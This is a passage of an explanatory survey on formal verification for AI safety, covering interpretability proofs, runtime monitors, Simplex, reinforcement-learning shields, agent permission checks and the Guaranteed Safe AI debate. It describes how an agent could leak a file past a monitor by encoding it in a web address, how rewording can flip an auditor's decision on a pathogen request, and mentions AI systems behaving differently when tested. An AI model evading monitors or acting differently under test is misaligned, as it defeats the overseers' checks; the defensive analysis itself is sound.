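*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound for less work. Later studies applied the method to other small mathematical tasks. In one of these tasks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026).

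Before *Interactions between crosscoder features*, people had to write every such proof by hand. The paper describes how to build one from a crosscoder, an extra network trained to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were vacuous for the whole model and informative only within single layers.

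Much of the error arose where several features acted on the same unit, so the team trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. In the standard version, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 10 per cent of what the full description achieved. With a moderate penalty, it preserved 63 per cent. This reduces the error that prevents a useful theorem about the model, but does not yet yield such a theorem.

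Other researchers use verifiers to check the explanations themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for some behaviour, and proves that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its experiments are on vision models.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for language models. Researchers often explain a layer by training a replacement network whose features are easier to label. In the paper's example, an auditor would block a request because the features indicate that "culture" refers to growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the features indicate workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through. For one type of replacement network on GPT-2, an early language model, swapping one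 word for a synonym changed most of the 20 strongest features in the most affected layer.

They then proved limits on how far a replacement can differ from the original layer when words change in this way. Training the replacement with verification in mind lowered the proved limit by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived a change of wording. Each proof covers only one layer, because the verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model.

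Ladner and Althoff attribute part of the problem to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym swaps. But some of those changes may be correct. Dictionaries list synonyms for each sense of a word, and a synonym for the wrong sense changes the sentence's meaning. Requiring the same prediction after every swap would repeat the mistake of requiring the same label for a 3 that has become a 5.

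## Verified code around an unverified model

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned model does its task can instead limit what its outputs can do. A small program checks each action the model outputs and passes it on only if it satisfies a stated rule. The proof is about this program, which is ordinary code with a short specification, so the proof holds whatever the model outputs.

On DARPA's helicopter, the seL4 kernel similarly confined a Linux system, so nobody had to prove anything about that system. But the Linux system only ran a camera, whereas a model that drives a car must be able to move the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore separates a model's capability from its authority. The learned controller may propose any manoeuvre, but it controls the machine only while the checks succeed.

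### A braking monitor

A runtime monitor is code that checks a system's actions while the system runs and blocks or replaces those that break a stated rule. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the rule is that the car must not hit it. Every half second, the controller proposes an acceleration, and the monitor either allows it or applies the brakes, which slow the car at 5 m/s².

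The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor calculates how much road the car would need to stop if it accelerated at that rate for half a second and then braked fully.

1. In half a second the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 21 m/s.
3. Braking from 21 m/s takes another 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.

The action needs 54.35 metres of clear road. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the monitor rejects the action and brakes, which takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

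| Proposed acceleration | Clear road needed | Decision at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 54.35 m | Refuse |
| 1 m/s² | 52.15 m | Refuse |
| 0 | 50 m | Allow |
| −5 m/s² (full braking) | 40 m | Allow |

In the third row, the car holds its speed with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Half a second later the obstacle will be 40 metres away and the car will have just enough room to stop, so the action satisfies the rule. A passenger would dislike it, but the specification is partial and doesn't cover comfort.

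The proof uses an invariant, as Hoare's proof of his division program did. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop in time.

1. *At the start.* The invariant must be true when the monitor takes over.
2. *After an allowed action.* The monitor allows an action only if its calculation shows that the invariant will hold at the end of the step.
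3. *After a refusal.* The car brakes for t seconds, covers vt − bt²/2 metres and slows to v − bt. Its stopping distance falls by v²/(2b) − (v − bt)²/(2b), which also equals vt − bt²/2. Both sides of the invariant shrink by the same amount, so it still holds. (If the car stops before the step ends, it has covered v²/(2b) metres, which is at most d.)

Nothing in this argument mentions the controller, which could be a neural network of any size, a program full of bugs or a person.

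### Wet roads and wrong distances

On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 66.7 metres. The monitor still brakes at 50 metres, as its specification requires, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The proof is correct, but it no longer applies because it assumed b = 5.

The designer could assume b = 3 from the start, but this would make trips slower on dry roads. Suppose the car must stop at an obstacle 100 metres away. If the monitor relies on 5 m/s², the car can keep its speed for 60 metres and stop after a total of 7 seconds. With 3 m/s², it has to start braking after 33 metres and takes 8.3 seconds. Checking more often recovers some of the lost performance. With a check every tenth of a second, the acceleration that needed 54.35 metres would need only 42.8.

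The monitor also relies on a distance measurement, which can be wrong. Suppose a learned sensor reports 60 metres when the obstacle is 50 metres away. The monitor allows the acceleration, because 54.35 is less than 60. Half a second later the car is 39.75 metres from the obstacle at 21 m/s and needs 44.1 metres to stop. Even if the sensor is accurate from then on and the monitor brakes at once, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s.

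If the sensor's distance readings were never more than 10 metres too high, the monitor could subtract 10 metres from each one. But proving that limit for a camera and a neural network would require the specification of perception that nobody can write. The monitor therefore protects much better against bad driving decisions than against bad perception.

### The Simplex architecture

The braking monitor is a small example of the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand, but not the advanced controller.

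According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the unverified controller may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. One example in the overview, Auto GCAS, keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. That manoeuvre alone could not complete a mission, but it only has to keep the aircraft safe.

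In the traditional design, a single bad proposal from the advanced controller hands control to the baseline controller permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network while the system runs so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. The guarantee does not depend on the retraining, which affects only how often the fallback takes over. The case studies include a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the decision module switch back, once the system is both safe and stable, and allows the fallback to perform worse.

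Certifying the baseline controller can be hard. Full braking is easy to analyse, but a group of aircraft on converging paths has no equally simple fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces the advance proof about the baseline controller with checks at runtime. Before committing to a new command, the system checks that the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety afterwards. Both controllers can then be neural networks. In one case study, networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof covers the checking procedure, so it still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

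### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. It learns partly from its mistakes, which is a problem if a mistake could wreck a robot it controls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that keeps the agent within a safety rule during and after training. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

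A shield must block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that break the rule immediately. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, has not crashed yet, but it will. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore counts a state as safe only if the agent has some strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the environment does. If there are finitely many states, a program can find the safe ones as follows.

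1. Start with every state that does not already break the rule.
2. Delete each state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The shield then permits the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

This calculation needs a formal model of the environment, although the agent can learn without one. The 2017 paper assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that somebody has built an abstraction of the environment that covers the safety rule.

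*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from the code of a simulated grid world. In one world, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. It may slip whatever it does, so the tool computes the probability that it ever touches the lava, and the user sets a threshold for that risk. In another world, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible. With the shield, the agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error, so a shield can also make training easier.

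The user of this tool never has to read the model. That is safe in a simulation, because the model and the world come from the same code. A real robot's surroundings have no source code, so somebody has to write the model and check it by observation.

### ModelPlex

The wet road broke an assumption that the braking monitor did not check. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, produces monitors that check such assumptions. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors test whether the real system still behaves as its formal model allows.

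The method starts from a theorem of the form

A → [α*]S.

Here α describes one round of the system, including the controller's decision and the motion that follows. The theorem means that if A is true at the start, S is true after any number of rounds. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how ModelPlex turns α into a test that compares the states before and after a round. The test succeeds if α could have produced the change. The test comes with a proof, so the engineers do not have to trust a handwritten monitor.

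The model predicts that half a second of full braking will reduce the car's speed from 20 to 17.5 m/s. On the wet road the speed falls only to 18.5 m/s, which the model rules out, so the monitor detects the failure. By then the car is 40.4 metres from the obstacle and needs 57 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision by braking. The monitor could still assume b = 3 for the rest of the journey. A better design would measure the road's grip before the car needed to brake.

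The 2018 paper extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. This helps with ordinary measurement error, but someone still has to specify how large the error can be.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. Such a monitor can use only what has happened so far, and it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before then.

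Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else after the payment. It cannot guarantee that the customer gets the service, because a program that halts breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce. Similarly, a car that never moved would never break the braking monitor's rule.

A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy, because secrecy is a hyperproperty (a property of sets of runs) and a monitor observes only one run. Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless behaviour.

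Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor that stops the program. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. The ten seconds will pass even if the monitor stops the program. If the limit is instead ten program steps, stopping the program prevents the violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) generalises this by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The braking monitor can withhold the command to accelerate but can only observe the car's motion, so it has to act while the obstacle is still tens of metres away.

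Stopping the controller would not help in the car, which would keep rolling. *More Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that can also suppress an action or insert new ones while the program continues, as the braking monitor does. These monitors are harder to combine. Schneider showed that monitors which only stop a program can be combined to enforce all their rules. But if one monitor brakes for an obstacle ahead and another accelerates away from a lorry behind, somebody has to prove that the car can satisfy both.

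### Permission checks for software agents

An AI agent that reads files and sends email acts only through requests to other programs. A monitor can stop each request before it takes effect, so it doesn't need to account for braking distance as a vehicle's monitor does.

One of the rules Schneider gave as an example in 2000 fits such agents well. It forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file, so the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read one.

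| Request | Has the agent read a file? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | No | Allow |
| Read a file | No | Allow, and remember it |
| Read another file | Yes | Allow |
| Send a message | Yes | Refuse |

The proof needs one invariant, that the monitor's memory contains "yes" whenever the agent has read a file. The proof holds for every language model, including one following hostile instructions hidden in a file.

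The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot change the monitor's memory and that every way of sending a message passes through the monitor. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send, some of them deep inside it. For instance, an agent that can open web pages can put the contents of a file into the address it requests. If the monitor counts only email as sending, the agent can leak the file without breaking the rule as written.

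The rule also makes the agent much less useful, because it can no longer read a report and email a summary of it. A narrower rule might block messages only if they go to outsiders and the agent has already read a confidential file. Someone then has to label the confidential files, and the proof does not cover labeling mistakes.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists "containing AI agents" among the projects' targets.

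### Rules about actions and harms in the world

How much a proof about a monitor is worth depends on what the monitor has to know in order to apply the rule.

| Rule | What decides whether an action keeps it |
|---|---|
| Never spend more than £100 a day | The agent's own payments |
| Never make a DNA sequence that is on this list | The requested sequence and the list |
| Never run into a stationary obstacle | The action, the brakes, the road and the distance |
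| Never make DNA that could harm anybody | The effect of any sequence on any human body |
| Never mislead a reader | What the reader already believes, and who else sees the text |

The first two rules concern the program's own actions, so a complete record of its requests is enough to check whether it followed them. Checking the obstacle rule requires a little physics, which engineers can measure and allow for. The last two rules concern harms that depend on biology or on people, and no monitor can check these rules without a model of how those harms happen.

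A proof about the DNA list does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so a machine that provably follows the second rule can still break the fourth.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to extend much further down the table. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed mathematical guarantees for machines in the physical world, such as DNA synthesizers and drones, and expected AI to help produce them. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that AI with general human-level abilities should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as selling a drug without them is. He also described another way to avoid verifying a network. His group used a program to extract the algorithm a trained network had learned for adding numbers and express it as Python code. They then proved in the verification language Dafny that the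 code adds any numbers correctly. As he acknowledged, this is a toy example, and addition has a perfect specification.

The most detailed proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components.

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
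- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion, the specification forbids collisions, and the proof of the invariant is the certificate. The world model has the same role as domain knowledge in Jackson and Zave's scheme, W, S ⊢ R, but Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. If the specification forbids actions likely to harm a person, the model has to predict which actions those are. This also requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They admit that these are hard to give in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

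They argue that tests cannot provide enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. A million miles of safe driving suggest a low accident rate only if conditions stay the same, and people may start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

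They use bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for modelling but weaker evidence for proof, because engineers calculating bridge loads produce estimates with safety margins rather than proofs.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that such guarantees will not be available in the near term for the threats that matter most.

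1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the world can be only as good as the model of the world.
2. The worst AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies.
3. Nobody can model these precisely enough, or measure their starting conditions.
4. AI will not remove these obstacles soon enough.
5. Strong guarantees against the worst threats are therefore out of reach for now.

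He supports the third premise with examples from current biology. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. A team at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the result.

Verifying a system's software can leave much of the system's risk in place, as Mars landings show. Engineers used a verification tool to check the Perseverance rover's landing software for internal faults. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

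He adds that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Somebody would have to take the machine apart to check, which a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the makers of a world model still have to convince everyone that it matches reality, and that they might as well spend the time studying the threats directly. He estimates that proving DNA is safe for humans would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

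### What the replies establish

Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of zero. A specification can contain a probability, so a proof might establish that the chance of some harm is at most 1 per cent. A commenter on Dickson's article objects that he attacks an impossible version of the DNA proposal, and that a narrower aim was a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The correction is fair, but such a proof would cover only the pathogens on a list, and much of the danger that worries people comes from new ones.

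Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answers the third premise in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. This is a good answer for the car, because nobody has to know exactly how well the brakes will grip as long as they always manage at least 3 m/s². Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose makers could not easily simulate the soft rubber of the bat. They represented it with three extra springs, and the robot still learned to beat most people. She notes that this model had no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can be sound.

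The answer is much weaker for people and biology. "The probability of harm is between 0 and 1" is a sound but useless bound for any DNA sequence. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Nobody seems to have a method that gives useful bounds in these areas, so Dickson's conclusion still holds for such harms.

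Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to a backup system if they disagree. She further proposes guarantees that cover only a short period, after which the system must be verified again. Another critic who commented on her reply called the hope for useful sound approximations "risible". This critic supported runtime monitoring but thought it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. ModelPlex is a counterexample to that last claim, because its guarantee depends on the model and its monitor checks whether the model still fits.

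A fallback needs a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. A car can stop, for example, and an aircraft can climb. Once a machine has released a dangerous virus or a program has published a damaging false claim, switching to a backup system will not undo the harm.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model moves the problem from checking the AI system to checking the world model, but the world model is sometimes easier to check. Measuring how well a car brakes takes an afternoon on a test track, while testing a network in every kind of traffic takes far longer. A world model helps little when it is as hard to check as the AI system was.

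Dickson granted that AI would help with writing proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications. In 2026 Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, which is consistent with his view because the specification, a short statement that the program does not crash, was already available. Those proofs do not show that AI can supply a trustworthy model of a human body.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

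Dalrymple set up a £59 million programme at ARIA to develop these ideas. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify the AI's outputs before they took effect.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities the specialised models were meant to have. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to its verification tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first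 round continues. One team in that round interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

Ammann has since become the programme's director, and Dalrymple is now its technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

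ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failure to model the world, so they do not prove Dickson right. But they move the money towards software, where people can state many useful rules about a program's own actions. Ammann accepts that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question, and treats this as an open problem. Her plan still includes physical systems, such as energy grids and medical devices, as later targets. Some of these would use the Simplex design, which combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.
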